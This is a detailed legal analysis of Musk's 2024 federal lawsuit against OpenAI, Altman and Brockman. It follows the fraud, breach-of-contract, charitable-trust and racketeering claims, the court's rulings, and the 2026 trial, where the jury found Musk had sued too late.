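# Musk v. OpenAI: the federal complaint of August 2024 and its fraud, contract and racketeering claims

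## The withdrawn state suit and the new federal complaint

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, filed *Musk v. Altman* on August 5, 2024 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. He sued the AI company OpenAI and two of its co-founders, chief executive Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. Musk had helped to start OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and had paid for much of its early work. He alleged that Altman and Brockman deceived him into doing so while they planned to profit from the result. His complaint included fraud, racketeering and breach of contract, among other claims. The case went to a jury in spring 2026, and the jury found that he had sued too late.

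OpenAI's founders incorporated the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., in Delaware on December 8, 2015. Musk and Altman co-chaired the board, and Brockman, who came from the payments company Stripe, became chief technology officer. *Complaint*, by Musk's lawyers Toberoff and Parkkinen (2024), puts his gifts at over $15 million in 2016, nearly $20 million in 2017 and more than $44 million in all. Musk left the board in February 2018 but kept giving until September 2020.

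From 2018 on, OpenAI surrounded its nonprofit with companies and partnerships that could take investors' money and pay them a return. Altman announced the best known of them, OpenAI, L.P., in March 2019 as a "capped-profit" company, in which investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in (100 times, for example). Microsoft became the main outside backer. In March 2023 Musk started a competitor, xAI.

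### The state suit

Musk first sued on February 29, 2024, in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court. He mainly claimed that OpenAI had broken a "Founding Agreement" by putting profit first, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk drops lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. Musk alleged that he funded the organisation and that, in return, Altman and Brockman agreed to keep it a nonprofit that would develop its technology for the public and keep its code open, according to ABC News' *Elon Musk sues OpenAI*.

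In March 2024, before replying in court, OpenAI released old emails from Musk which, ABC News reported, showed that he had earlier supported making it a for-profit company. *OpenAI pushes back on Musk after lawsuit* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) quoted the company's complaint that he "sued us when we started making meaningful progress". OpenAI's court papers followed within days and were at least as harsh, as the headline *Sam Altman's OpenAI comes out swinging against 'incoherent' and 'frivolous' Elon Musk* (Hetzner, 2024) suggests. Hetzner also reported Altman's fear that the suit was a ruse to get at OpenAI's proprietary technology.

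Musk also tried to have the judge replaced. California lets a party remove an assigned judge once by swearing that the judge is prejudiced, without proving it. Jablon (2024) made that sworn statement for Musk on May 3 in *Plaintiff Elon Musk's Motion for Peremptory Challenge to Judge Ethan P. Schulman*.

Musk dropped the suit in June, the day before a scheduled hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it. He gave no reason at the time, and the court dismissed the case without prejudice, which left him free to sue again. An explanation appeared almost two years later in a *California* magazine profile of Marc Toberoff, a lawyer who had just begun advising Musk when he dropped the suit (Dotan, 2026). According to the profile, Toberoff already wanted to file a bigger case and feared that a loss at the hearing would hurt that case, so he told the team to withdraw immediately. The account flatters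 Toberoff, who gave several interviews for the profile, but it fits the timing better than any other available explanation.

### What the refiling changed

Toberoff was an unusual choice because he had made his name in Hollywood, winning back film and television rights for writers and their heirs. He also produces films. Within weeks he replaced the firm Irell & Manella on the case, and in August he filed an 83-page complaint with fifteen counts.

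Axios' *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and Sam Altman again* (2024) noted that the new complaint, like the old one, accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the founding agreement. In the state suit, Musk argued mainly that OpenAI had broken a promise. In the federal complaint, he argued that Altman and Brockman were lying when they made the promise, and that they had "assiduously manipulated" him into co-founding the nonprofit. The change affects the damages Musk could win as well as the two men's reputations. California courts do not award punitive damages for breach of contract alone, but they can for fraud, and a successful racketeering claim triples the damages.

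OpenAI gave the same answer to the second suit as to the first. A spokesperson told reporters that "Elon's prior emails continue to speak for themselves."

Federal courts can hear only certain kinds of cases, and Musk gave two reasons why they could hear his. First, some of his claims arose under federal statutes, chiefly the racketeering law and the Lanham Act, which covers trademarks and false advertising. A federal court hearing such claims may also decide state-law claims about the same events. Second, federal courts can hear disputes between citizens of different states when more than $75,000 is at stake, and Musk lived in Texas while the defendants were based in California.

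| Family | Counts | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | I–III | Promissory fraud (making a promise with no intention of keeping it); constructive fraud (misleading someone to whom one owes a duty of trust, whether or not one meant to); aiding and abetting fraud |
| Racketeering (civil RICO) | IV–V | Violating the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act; conspiring to violate it |
| Contract and unjust enrichment | VI–IX | Breach of an express contract; breach of an implied-in-fact contract (one that the parties' conduct shows); breach of the implied duty of good faith; unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping a benefit, even without a contract) |
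| The rest | X–XV | False advertising under the Lanham Act; unfair competition and false advertising under California law; aiding and abetting breach of fiduciary duty; interference with contract; a declaration of the parties' rights |

Most of these counts rest on the same events. A plaintiff in an American court may plead alternative theories even when they could not all succeed. Musk could therefore claim that he had an express contract, or failing that an implied one, and that even without either, OpenAI should not keep what it had gained from his money.

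### Defendants and relief

The August complaint named 24 defendants: Altman, Brockman, OpenAI, Inc. and 21 for-profit entities. The 21 include one business twice, because OpenAI, L.P. became OpenAI OpCo, LLC in a conversion in January 2023. Eleven belonged to the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund, and six of those had existed for only a few months. Toberoff and Parkkinen called the arrangement a "shell game", but they conceded that there was little wrong with a nonprofit using a for-profit company to help raise funds, and wrote that "the issue here is one of degree". The existence of a for-profit arm therefore could not by itself be the wrong, and Musk had to show that this one went too far or that Altman and Brockman had promised him something stricter.

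Microsoft was not yet a defendant, though Musk accused it at length of gaining control over the nonprofit and its technology.

Musk asked for damages in an amount to be fixed at trial, triple damages on the racketeering counts, and punitive damages. He also wanted a full accounting of what the defendants had earned from his contributions, an injunction against the conduct he complained of, and an order that they keep their promises to him. He asked for a constructive trust, which would treat the defendants as holding certain property for him as its rightful owner. In several counts he asked the court to order them to give him all profits and assets traceable to his gifts. His claim to those profits is in tension with the opening lines of the complaint, which present the case as one of "altruism versus greed".

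In the last count, Musk alleged that OpenAI, Inc. had given Microsoft an exclusive licence that covered only "pre-AGI" technology. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. The nonprofit's board was responsible for deciding when OpenAI had reached AGI, and it had made no such finding. Musk asked the court to declare the licence void, arguing that it violated both the nonprofit's mission and its agreement with him. If the judge upheld the licence, he wanted a ruling that GPT-4, GPT-4T, GPT-4o and OpenAI's other next-generation models were already AGI, so that Microsoft would have no right to them.

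OpenAI's own website gave solid support to one part of this argument by stating that the company's commercial terms with Microsoft excluded AGI. The claim that GPT-4 was AGI was much weaker. Musk relied on Microsoft researchers who wrote that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early version of AGI, but they called it "yet still incomplete" in the same sentence. Toberoff and Parkkinen themselves wrote that it would be "a short walk" from OpenAI's existing technology to a "complete" AGI system, conceding that some distance remained.

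The definition of AGI was also a problem. The state complaint described AGI as a machine with intelligence for a wide variety of tasks, like a human, which a chatbot of 2024 could arguably meet. OpenAI's website set a higher bar, defining AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". A judge would have had to decide which definition governed the licence, and then whether a court could overrule OpenAI's board, to which the licence had left the question. Musk sought these rulings without having sued Microsoft, the other party to the licence.

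### The judge

Musk asked for the San Francisco division of the US District Court for the Northern District of California because much of what he complained of had happened in that city. His complaint is numbered 3:24-cv-04722, but the case continued as 4:24-cv-04722-YGR. In the court's public list, *Cases of Interest*, San Francisco case numbers begin with 3 and Oakland case numbers with 4. YGR stands for Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who sits in Oakland.

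President Obama appointed her in 2011 (Fortune, 2025). She was already known for *Epic Games v. Apple*, the dispute over Apple's App Store commission. Local News Matters' *Before the bell rings* (2026) reports that she ruled for Apple on the antitrust claims but against it on one point of California competition law, and later held the company in contempt for violating her injunction.

### The amended complaint

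In October 2024 OpenAI filed a motion to dismiss. To decide such a motion, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether the law would then give a remedy. If it would not, she dismisses the claim, either with leave to amend, which lets the plaintiff rewrite it and try again, or with prejudice, which ends it. A claim that survives may "proceed", but it has not been proved. OpenAI also argued that Musk had been using the courts for "an edge" ever since he launched a rival, according to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*.

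On November 14, 2024, Musk amended the complaint that OpenAI had challenged. The new version had 107 pages and 26 counts. The August filing had 15 claims, not the 26 that Local News Matters reports. An amended complaint supersedes the original, so the 2025 rulings concern the November version.

The amended complaint added two plaintiffs, Shivon Zilis and xAI. Fortune (2025) reported that Zilis is a former OpenAI board member who has helped run several of Musk's businesses and is the mother of four of his children. She sued on behalf of OpenAI, Inc., on the theory that its leaders would not protect it. xAI alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft had pressed investors not to fund competitors.

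The new defendants were Microsoft and two people with ties to both companies. Reid Hoffman had sat on both companies' boards. Deannah Templeton, a longtime Microsoft employee, had held a non-voting observer's seat on OpenAI's board until July 2024. Musk also listed California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who had not responded to efforts to add him as a plaintiff.

The most important addition was a claim for breach of charitable trust. A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a charitable purpose, and the holder must then use it for that purpose. Musk argued that his donations had created such a trust, so OpenAI could not become a for-profit business or transfer its assets to one. This gave him a stronger legal basis than the August complaint had, because he could now argue that OpenAI owed a duty to the public as well as to him, and that he could enforce that duty as the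 donor.

In November 2024 Musk also asked the court to block OpenAI's planned conversion until trial, relying on this claim. Gonzalez Rogers heard argument on February 4, 2025 and denied the request on March 4. Unlike a motion to dismiss, such a request depends on evidence. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) found that nobody disputed the $44 million, but that apart from emails there was no contract or gift document with terms. Whether the emails amounted to a trust or a contract was "a toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction.

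She nonetheless refused to dismiss the trust claim for lack of standing (the right to bring a claim at all), because the modern trend in the law is to let donors sue to enforce such a trust. Two other new counts failed for lack of standing. One concerned Hoffman's and Templeton's overlapping roles, which had ended before Musk sued over them. The other accused OpenAI's directors of self-dealing. California law lets only certain people sue over that, including current members of the nonprofit, and Musk and Zilis were former members.

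She then offered to split the case into phases. The trust claim, and perhaps the contract claims that overlapped with it, could go to trial in the fall of 2025, while everything else waited. She thought the full case would probably not be ready until 2027 or 2028.

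## The fraud claims: was Musk deceived into founding and funding OpenAI?

The August complaint begins with two fraud counts against Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, Inc. To prove promissory fraud, Musk had to show that the two men lied to him. He could prove constructive fraud without showing a lie, but he had to show that they owed him a special duty.

### What Musk had to prove

Fraud in California has five elements: a misrepresentation (a false statement, a concealment or a failure to disclose), knowledge that it is false, intent to make someone rely on it, justifiable reliance by that person, and resulting damage. Gonzalez Rogers (2025), in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, took this list from *Lazar v. Superior Court*, a 1996 California Supreme Court decision.

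A promise fits this list awkwardly because it concerns the future and is neither true nor false when made. Under *Lazar*, as Gonzalez Rogers (2026) explained in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a promise to do something implies an intention to do it, so anyone who promises without that intention misstates a present fact, their own state of mind.

Musk's claim therefore depended on what Altman and Brockman intended when they made their promises. If Altman meant what he wrote in 2015 and concluded three years later that a nonprofit could not raise enough money, he would have broken a promise, and Musk might have had a contract claim, but not a fraud claim. If Altman planned all along to convert OpenAI once its technology was valuable, the fraud took place in 2015, and his later conduct is only evidence of it.

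Constructive fraud requires a relationship of trust, a breach of the duty it creates, reliance and damage. Musk based the duty on a California statute about charitable fundraising. Toberoff and Parkkinen argued that people who solicit money for a charity must use it for the purpose they declared, and that Altman and Brockman were liable "regardless of whether they intended to deceive him". In a later motion, OpenAI (2025) replied that the statute covers appeals to the public, not to a charity's own members. Musk was a member until he left the board in February 2018, and OpenAI said it never solicited him after that. It also argued that only the attorney general could enforce the duty. Gonzalez Rogers instead based the duty on the alleged contract or charitable trust, so this claim depended on the claims about those two.

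### The emails

Musk's account begins in March 2015, when Altman asked him to help draft an open letter urging the US government to regulate AI. On May 25 Altman wrote to him that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed an AI "Manhattan Project" whose technology would belong to the world "via some sort of nonprofit". Musk answered, "Probably worth a conversation." On June 24 Altman sent a more detailed plan, in which a foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and Musk agreed. In November, according to his lawyers, Toberoff and Parkkinen, Musk agreed to fund OpenAI on the condition that it would be a nonprofit, share its research openly and put safety before profit.

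The May 25 email helps Musk less than it appears to in his fraud count, where his lawyers end the quotation at the word "nonprofit". Earlier in the complaint, they quote the rest of the sentence, in which Altman added that the people working on the project would "get startup-like compensation if it works". This shows that Altman mentioned private reward from the start, though those words do not disclose a plan to convert the nonprofit.

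The lawyers relied on an email that Brockman sent Musk on November 22 as direct evidence of bad intent in 2015. Brockman hoped that OpenAI would enter the field as "a neutral group", and called this "the best way to bootstrap ourselves into being a leading research institution". Toberoff and Parkkinen wrote that he had "essentially admitted" that the nonprofit was a hook for donors. This reading is strained, because Brockman was writing to Musk, the alleged victim, and a person can sincerely believe that neutrality is both right and useful. The goal he named was also a research institution, not a profitable company.

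Some of the promises had exceptions. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation committed it to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". A draft post that Musk received in March 2017 promised to share research "unless there is evidence that doing so would harm humanity". The promise about profit was firmer, since the certificate ruled out "the private gain of any person".

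By 2017 OpenAI needed money. At its launch it had announced that donors had committed $1 billion, but OpenAI says its tax filings show only about $133.2 million in contributions between 2016 and 2020. The founders began to discuss a for-profit structure. On September 20, 2017, Musk told the others to leave or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would stop funding it until they made "a firm commitment to stay". Altman replied the next day, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman sent a similar assurance through Zilis.

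Toberoff and Parkkinen called Altman's reply "a lie". In August 2024, however, they had no private document from 2017 to prove it, and they inferred his intention from what OpenAI did later.

OpenAI could answer by pointing to Musk's own conduct. Musk concedes in the complaint that he "briefly toyed" with using Tesla as OpenAI's "cash cow", and OpenAI dated his proposal to February 2018, months after his ultimatum. If he was willing to attach the lab to a for-profit carmaker, it is harder to believe that he gave his money because the lab was a nonprofit. But a donor can consider one for-profit plan and still be misled about another. Gonzalez Rogers also noted that Musk insisted throughout the 2017 talks that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor".

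On March 6, 2019, Altman emailed Musk a draft announcement of OpenAI, L.P., the capped-profit company. The draft put OpenAI's mission ahead of returns for investors, and Musk cited it as another false reassurance. OpenAI argued that the email proved he knew about the for-profit business more than five years before he sued. Musk's lawyers also cited most of these messages in the racketeering counts as alleged wire fraud.

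### What the payments imply

The complaint lists 53 payments from Musk to OpenAI, totalling $44,563,500. Grouping them by whether Musk made them before Altman's reassurance of September 21, 2017, between that date and Altman's notice of March 2019, or after the notice shows how much he could have paid because of each alleged lie.

| Period | Payments | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reassurance (May 2016 to September 15, 2017) | 16 | $34,103,500 |
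| Between the reassurance and the notice | 18 | $4,950,000 |
| After the notice (March 22, 2019 to September 14, 2020) | 19 | $5,510,000 |

Musk could not have relied on a statement that Altman had not yet made. To recover the $34.1 million, about three-quarters of the total, he had to base his claim on the promises of 2015 and 2016 and prove that they were insincere when made, but his evidence of intent was weakest for those years.

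The September 2017 reassurance could have induced at most the $10.5 million that Musk gave afterward. None of those payments exceeded $390,000, and most were monthly sums of $290,000, which fits the office rent he was covering. OpenAI argued that he had ended his significant funding in August 2017, a month before the exchange with Altman. His large gifts did not resume after the reassurance. Still, Musk had threatened to stop funding OpenAI altogether, and if a lie kept him paying, $10.5 million is a substantial loss.

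Musk's 19 payments after the March 2019 notice are the hardest for him to explain. He made them knowing that OpenAI had a for-profit arm, so either he did not object to it or, as he argued, he did not understand how far it would go.

The fraud claims also faced a three-year deadline under California law, which runs from when the victim discovered the fraud or had reason to. Musk made the last of his 53 payments in September 2020 and sued in August 2024, so his claim was in time only if he had neither discovered the fraud nor had reason to before August 2021. This made it risky for him to describe his doubts about Altman in 2017, because strong doubts would weaken his claim to have relied on Altman and might mean that the three years had started earlier.

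Later accounts often give a lower total. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) puts it at $38 million, the figure that Gonzalez Rogers used in January 2026 after the two sides had exchanged evidence. She counted gifts of $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million in rent. Subtracting the rent leaves about $25 million, or five quarterly gifts. She did not explain why her figure was roughly $6.5 million lower than the complaint's, although in March 2025 she had treated $44 million as undisputed.

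### The ruling of May 2025

OpenAI followed its October 2024 motion to dismiss with another against the amended complaint, which Gonzalez Rogers decided on May 1, 2025.

Both main fraud claims survived. Gonzalez Rogers had said in March that it was a "toss-up" whether OpenAI had made binding promises, but the standard for surviving a motion to dismiss is lower than the one she applied then. She found that Musk had adequately alleged that the defendants promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit to get his money, while intending to use it to build a for-profit venture. She also found their statements too specific to be puffery, meaning vague talk that nobody should take as a commitment.

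OpenAI also argued that Altman's 2019 email had started the three-year limitations period. The judge answered that the email did not relate to OpenAI, Inc., the corporation central to the alleged promises, and that she could not decide the deadline on the record before her. The distinction was generous to Musk, who treated the for-profit arm as the foundation of the alleged scheme, but it has some force because a nonprofit that sets up a company has not yet converted itself into one.

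The claim of aiding and abetting fraud failed. Musk had described the for-profit entities as extensions of OpenAI, and under California law an agent cannot aid and abet its own principal. The claim also failed against Microsoft, which Musk had added to this count. The alleged false promises were made between 2015 and early 2019, but Microsoft allegedly began helping with the for-profit shift in July 2019. It could not have assisted promises that had already been made, and learning later that Altman had made them did not mean it knew they were lies.

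The false advertising claim under California law also failed. Musk had cited OpenAI's launch announcement of December 2015, in which it pledged to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". But according to the amended complaint, he had already agreed to fund the project that June (according to the August complaint, he committed money in November). His own exhibits also showed that he had helped write the announcement. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that he would need to identify misleading public statements that he had not helped write. Her reasoning also weakens part of the fraud claim, because Musk's lawyers had quoted the same announcement there as a promise made to him. He could still argue that he helped write it without knowing that the others did not mean it.

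### Brockman's notes

In October 2025 OpenAI asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial, arguing that the evidence left nothing for a jury to decide. It said the fraud theory now rested on two communications from September 2017: Altman's email about the nonprofit structure and the assurances Zilis had passed on. By this account, little was left of the original charge that Altman and Brockman manipulated Musk into co-founding OpenAI, and the remaining charge was that they misled him into staying as a donor. OpenAI also argued that Altman's "enthusiasm" was an expression of feeling and could not be a false statement of fact.

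But Musk now had evidence that his lawyers had lacked in August 2024. OpenAI had handed over Brockman's private notes, and Gonzalez Rogers quoted them at length. In September 2017 Brockman wrote of "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" On November 6, after he and Altman had reassured Musk, he wrote that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and then "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". The most damaging remark came a line later, when he wrote "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He expected that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him", and days later he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

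These notes are strong evidence that at least one founder wanted a for-profit while Musk was hearing the opposite, but they don't prove fraud. Brockman wrote the entries about commitment more than six weeks after Altman's email, and they record his own thoughts, not Altman's. Some entries are also evidence against fraud. Brockman wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him", and that converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". He seems to have been weighing what he could honestly tell Musk as well as what he wanted. After writing the notes, however, he kept assuring Musk until January 2018 that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit.

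Gonzalez Rogers held that the notes "could be read to suggest" an intent to deceive. When she summarised them, she wrote that a statement of commitment would be "a lie" but left out Brockman's condition about what happened three months later. The omission makes the passage sound more like a confession than it is. It probably did not change the result, because at this stage she had to read the evidence in the light most favourable to Musk.

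She had signalled the outcome at a hearing on January 7, 2026, saying "there's plenty of evidence", according to Eslinger's *OpenAI Can't Ax Musk's Fraud Claim Over For-Profit Plan* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won't Shake Musk's Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026) reported that she also said a jury must decide whether Altman had promised at OpenAI's founding not to convert it. She therefore treated the founding as still in dispute, even though OpenAI said the theory had narrowed.

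Gonzalez Rogers followed with a written order on January 15. OpenAI's best evidence against reliance was Musk's testimony that in 2017 he had begun to suspect he was "being swindled". She wrote that a suspicion did not conclusively show that he knew he could not trust the two men. They had reassured him afterwards, and he had kept paying. He also testified that he agreed to keep funding OpenAI once he understood that it would continue as an open-source nonprofit.

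The evidence on timing was closer. Altman sent Musk the proposed terms of OpenAI, L.P. in August 2018 and the draft announcement in March 2019, and Musk answered neither. After press coverage that month, he asked Altman to "be explicit that I have no financial interest in the for-profit arm". In September 2020, the month of his last payment, he wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". That remark is hard to reconcile with the claim that he had no reason to investigate before August 2021.

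Musk responded that OpenAI had changed gradually and disclosed little. In a March 2019 message, Altman said that investors "should never expect a profit", yet the cap on their profits was above $250 billion. OpenAI had also moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told Musk about the size of the cap or the extent of the transfer. Musk said he learned the full truth only in 2023. Gonzalez Rogers left it to the jury to determine when he had discovered the alleged fraud, and the jury later decided the whole case on whether he had sued too late.

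The constructive fraud claim survived because the charitable trust claim did. OpenAI had argued that Musk gave up any legal interest in the money by sending it through intermediaries. The first $10 million went through YC.org, which sponsored OpenAI while OpenAI waited for tax-exempt status. Later gifts went through donor-advised funds, which take ownership of a donation and let the donor recommend where it goes. Gonzalez Rogers found that the funds had paid OpenAI on Musk's recommendation, and that this was enough for him to sue.

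Toberoff told reporters that the ruling confirmed "substantial evidence that OpenAI's leadership made knowingly false assurances", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. That fairly describes the evidence as Musk presented it, but the judge had decided only that a reasonable jury could accept it.

### Why Musk dropped the claims

Three months later, in April 2026, Musk agreed to drop both fraud claims and told the court that he would "not seek an award for himself", according to *Musk pledges no direct financial benefit in US OpenAI case* (MLex, 2026). The pledge addressed the judge's concern that he would use the trial to enrich himself. She allowed the withdrawal on April 24, leaving only the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to *2 Fraud Claims Dropped From Upcoming Musk-OpenAI Trial* (Mealey's,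 2026).

Musk said he dropped the fraud claims to "streamline" the case, according to *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026). OpenAI had always called his claims baseless harassment, but that month it mainly accused him of a "legal ambush" over the remedies he had proposed shortly before trial.

Musk probably withdrew the fraud claims more because of his recent pledge not to take personal damages than to simplify the case. Fraud could have brought him such damages, including punitive damages. To keep the claims, he would also have had to prove that he trusted Altman in 2017, contrary to his own testimony about being swindled. Jury selection was due to begin three days after the judge's decision, and neither of the two remaining claims required the jury to find that anyone had lied.

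## The racketeering claims: why fraud alone was not enough

In August 2025, Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Musk's racketeering claims for the second time. Musk dropped the fraud claims himself eight months later. Both sets of claims rested on the same promises, but the racketeering law requires much more than a lie that costs someone money.

### What RICO is for

Congress passed the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act in 1970 to fight organised crime. Prosecutors could already charge a gangster with extortion or arson. The new law also let them charge him with taking over or running a legitimate business or union through a series of such crimes. The list of qualifying crimes includes wire fraud, a scheme to get money or property by deception using interstate communications such as phone calls, emails or bank transfers. Because almost every business fraud now involves email, the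 law can apply far beyond organised crime.

Congress also let private victims sue. A plaintiff who proves an injury to "business or property" recovers three times the loss plus legal fees, whereas in most American lawsuits each side pays its own lawyers even if it wins. Plaintiffs soon used the law against ordinary companies. In *Sedima v. Imrex* (1985), the Supreme Court acknowledged this but said that only Congress could narrow the statute. It also held that private plaintiffs can sue even if the defendant has not been convicted of a crime.

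OpenAI's lawyers wrote in October 2024 that Musk's old contract case was now "larded with allegations of fraud, racketeering, and false advertising", according to Fortune (2024).

### What the claims were worth

Toberoff and Parkkinen put Musk's contributions at $44,811,795 in these counts, made up of $44,563,500 in wire transfers and $248,295 in Tesla Model 3 cars. Three times the total is $134,435,385. Musk later sought up to $134 billion at trial, according to Fortune (2026), but the resemblance is a coincidence. The racketeering claims were no longer in the case by then, and he wanted the larger sum to go to OpenAI's charitable arm.

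Musk could have received at most $134.4 million, and only if the alleged crimes had caused every gift. Tripling the $38 million figure that Gonzalez Rogers used in January 2026 would have given $114 million. If a jury had found that the alleged crimes caused only the gifts that followed Altman's September 2017 reassurance, Musk would have received about $31 million.

Timing could have reduced the award further. Civil RICO claims have a four-year deadline, a year longer than the deadline for fraud. Only Musk's last two payments, totaling $580,000, fell within four years of the August complaint. To recover the rest, he again had to show that he could not have discovered his loss sooner.

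### The enterprise and its managers

Musk relied mainly on 18 U.S.C. § 1962(c), which forbids anyone employed by or associated with an enterprise from conducting its affairs through a pattern of racketeering activity. He named the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., as the enterprise and accused Altman, Brockman and the for-profit entities of using wire fraud to run it.

A racketeering defendant must be distinct from the enterprise, which is why Musk sued OpenAI, Inc. for fraud but left it out of the racketeering counts. In the leading case, *Cedric Kushner Promotions v. King* (2001), a boxing promoter sued another promoter, Don King, the president and sole owner of his company. The Supreme Court held unanimously that King was distinct from the company, because the law treats a corporation as separate even from its only owner. Altman and Brockman therefore met this requirement easily.

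The for-profit entities were a harder case, because King was a human being and the Court did not decide when a subsidiary is distinct from its parent. Musk's lawyers described these companies as "so intertwined with OpenAI, Inc." that they effectively managed it. That supported the charge that they ran the nonprofit, but it also made it harder to treat them as distinct from it.

A defendant must also take some part in operating or managing the enterprise, and must be conducting the enterprise's affairs and not just their own. The Supreme Court held this in *Reves v. Ernst & Young* (1993), ruling against people who had lent money to a failed farmers' cooperative and sued its auditors.

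As chief executive and chief technology officer, Altman and Brockman plainly helped to manage OpenAI. Toberoff and Parkkinen also gave an account of how Altman kept control. The board dismissed him on November 17, 2023. He returned four days later, allegedly after he and Microsoft had pressured the directors, and then removed those who had voted him out. The lawyers alleged that the defendants had "infiltrated" the nonprofit, a term that fits the gangsters Congress had in mind better than it fits two of its founders. The events of that week may show that Altman had power over OpenAI, but they do not show that he exercised it through wire fraud.

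### The alleged wire fraud

Toberoff and Parkkinen listed eight communications dated between May 2015 and March 2019, including Altman's proposals for a nonprofit lab and his later reassurances. They also relied on Musk's bank transfers. A transfer can count as wire fraud, even though it contains no lie, if it helps carry out a dishonest scheme.

RICO requires at least two such acts within ten years, so Musk had more than enough messages, but their dates and senders caused more difficulty. Three of the eight entries are emails sent before OpenAI, Inc. existed, when Altman and Brockman could not yet have been conducting its affairs. Brockman wrote only one of the listed emails, and it is among those three. He was also copied on the draft post sent to Musk in March 2017, but Musk's lawyers did not name its sender. To hold Brockman liable under § 1962(c), they had to rely on the claim that he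 aided the others, or on messages they had not listed.

The dates were a bigger problem for the case against the for-profit entities. OpenAI, L.P. and its general partner were formed in September 2018, after seven of the eight entries. OpenAI formed another entity three days after Musk's last payment and started forming its Startup Fund companies in July 2021. The companies formed after that payment might have profited from Musk's money, but they could not have helped to obtain it. Toberoff and Parkkinen nonetheless alleged that each for-profit entity had taken part in "numerous acts of wire fraud".

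Other allegations concern Altman's investments. Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman owned 7.6% of Reddit and gained $69 million when its shares rose after a deal with OpenAI. They also cited a $51 million order for chips from Rain AI, in which Altman held a stake, and talks about buying electricity from his company Helion Energy. They made these allegations "on information and belief", meaning that Musk believed them but did not know them first-hand. Such deals might breach a director's duty to a charity, but self-dealing is not on RICO's list of crimes, and the lawyers did not explain how the deals had deceived Musk into giving money.

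### One scheme and one main victim

The hardest element was the pattern, which the Supreme Court defined in *H.J. Inc. v. Northwestern Bell* (1989). Customers in that case accused a telephone company of bribing state regulators to approve excessive rates. A lower court had dismissed the case because all the alleged bribes served a single scheme. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that one scheme can be enough if the crimes are related and amount to, or threaten, continuing criminal activity.

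The alleged crimes against Musk were clearly related, since they had the same purpose and victim and mostly the same perpetrator. Continuity was more doubtful. The *2021 RICO Guide*, a handbook by the law firm Jenner & Block, divides continuity into two kinds. Closed-ended continuity is a series of crimes that has ended but lasted a substantial time. Open-ended continuity is a threat that the crimes will go on. Musk claimed both, alleging a pattern that began in March 2015 and was continuing when he sued.

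The listed messages span nearly four years, much longer than the few weeks or months the Court had said would be too short. But deceiving one donor over several years is still a single fraud. In *Medallion Television v. SelecTV* (1987), the federal appeals court that covers California rejected a racketeering claim based on one alleged fraud against one victim. Two years later, *H.J. Inc.* made it easier to base a pattern on one scheme. The underlying objection still applied, because a fraud designed to get one person's money ends once he has paid and does not by itself threaten anyone else.

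Toberoff and Parkkinen replied that the scheme had also deceived other donors, the scientists who joined OpenAI, and the public. They argued that the scheme was continuing, since OpenAI was still forming for-profit companies and promoting its nonprofit mission. Its website had carried some of the same promises since December 2015.

This reply was strongest on the other donors, who by OpenAI's own figures gave roughly twice as much as Musk did. If Altman had lied to many of them as well, the lying would look much more like a way of running a charity than like part of a dispute between two founders. But Musk's lawyers did not name any of these donors in the racketeering counts, or say who had lied to them and when. They also did not say what the scientists had lost, and OpenAI had paid the scientists for their work. The new companies added little to Musk's argument, since forming a company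 is not fraud.

### The conspiracy count

Musk also sued under § 1962(d), which forbids conspiring to violate the other provisions. A conspirator does not have to personally commit two of the listed crimes, so this count could have filled some of the gaps in the case against Brockman. But Musk would still have had to show an agreement to run OpenAI through racketeering.

There was little evidence of an agreement. Toberoff and Parkkinen inferred it from the defendants' conduct and said that further proof was "peculiarly within the knowledge and control of Defendants". That is often true of conspiracies, but it meant they had no message in which Altman and Brockman agreed to deceive donors. They also argued that the companies knew whatever Altman and Brockman knew. On that theory, much of the alleged conspiracy was an agreement between the two men and companies they directed.

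### The first dismissal

Musk broadened the racketeering claims before the judge ruled on the original version. The *First Amended Complaint* (2024) added claims under § 1962(a), which forbids investing the proceeds of racketeering in an enterprise, and § 1962(b), which forbids using racketeering to gain or keep control of one. Musk and xAI brought these claims together, and Microsoft was now among the defendants.

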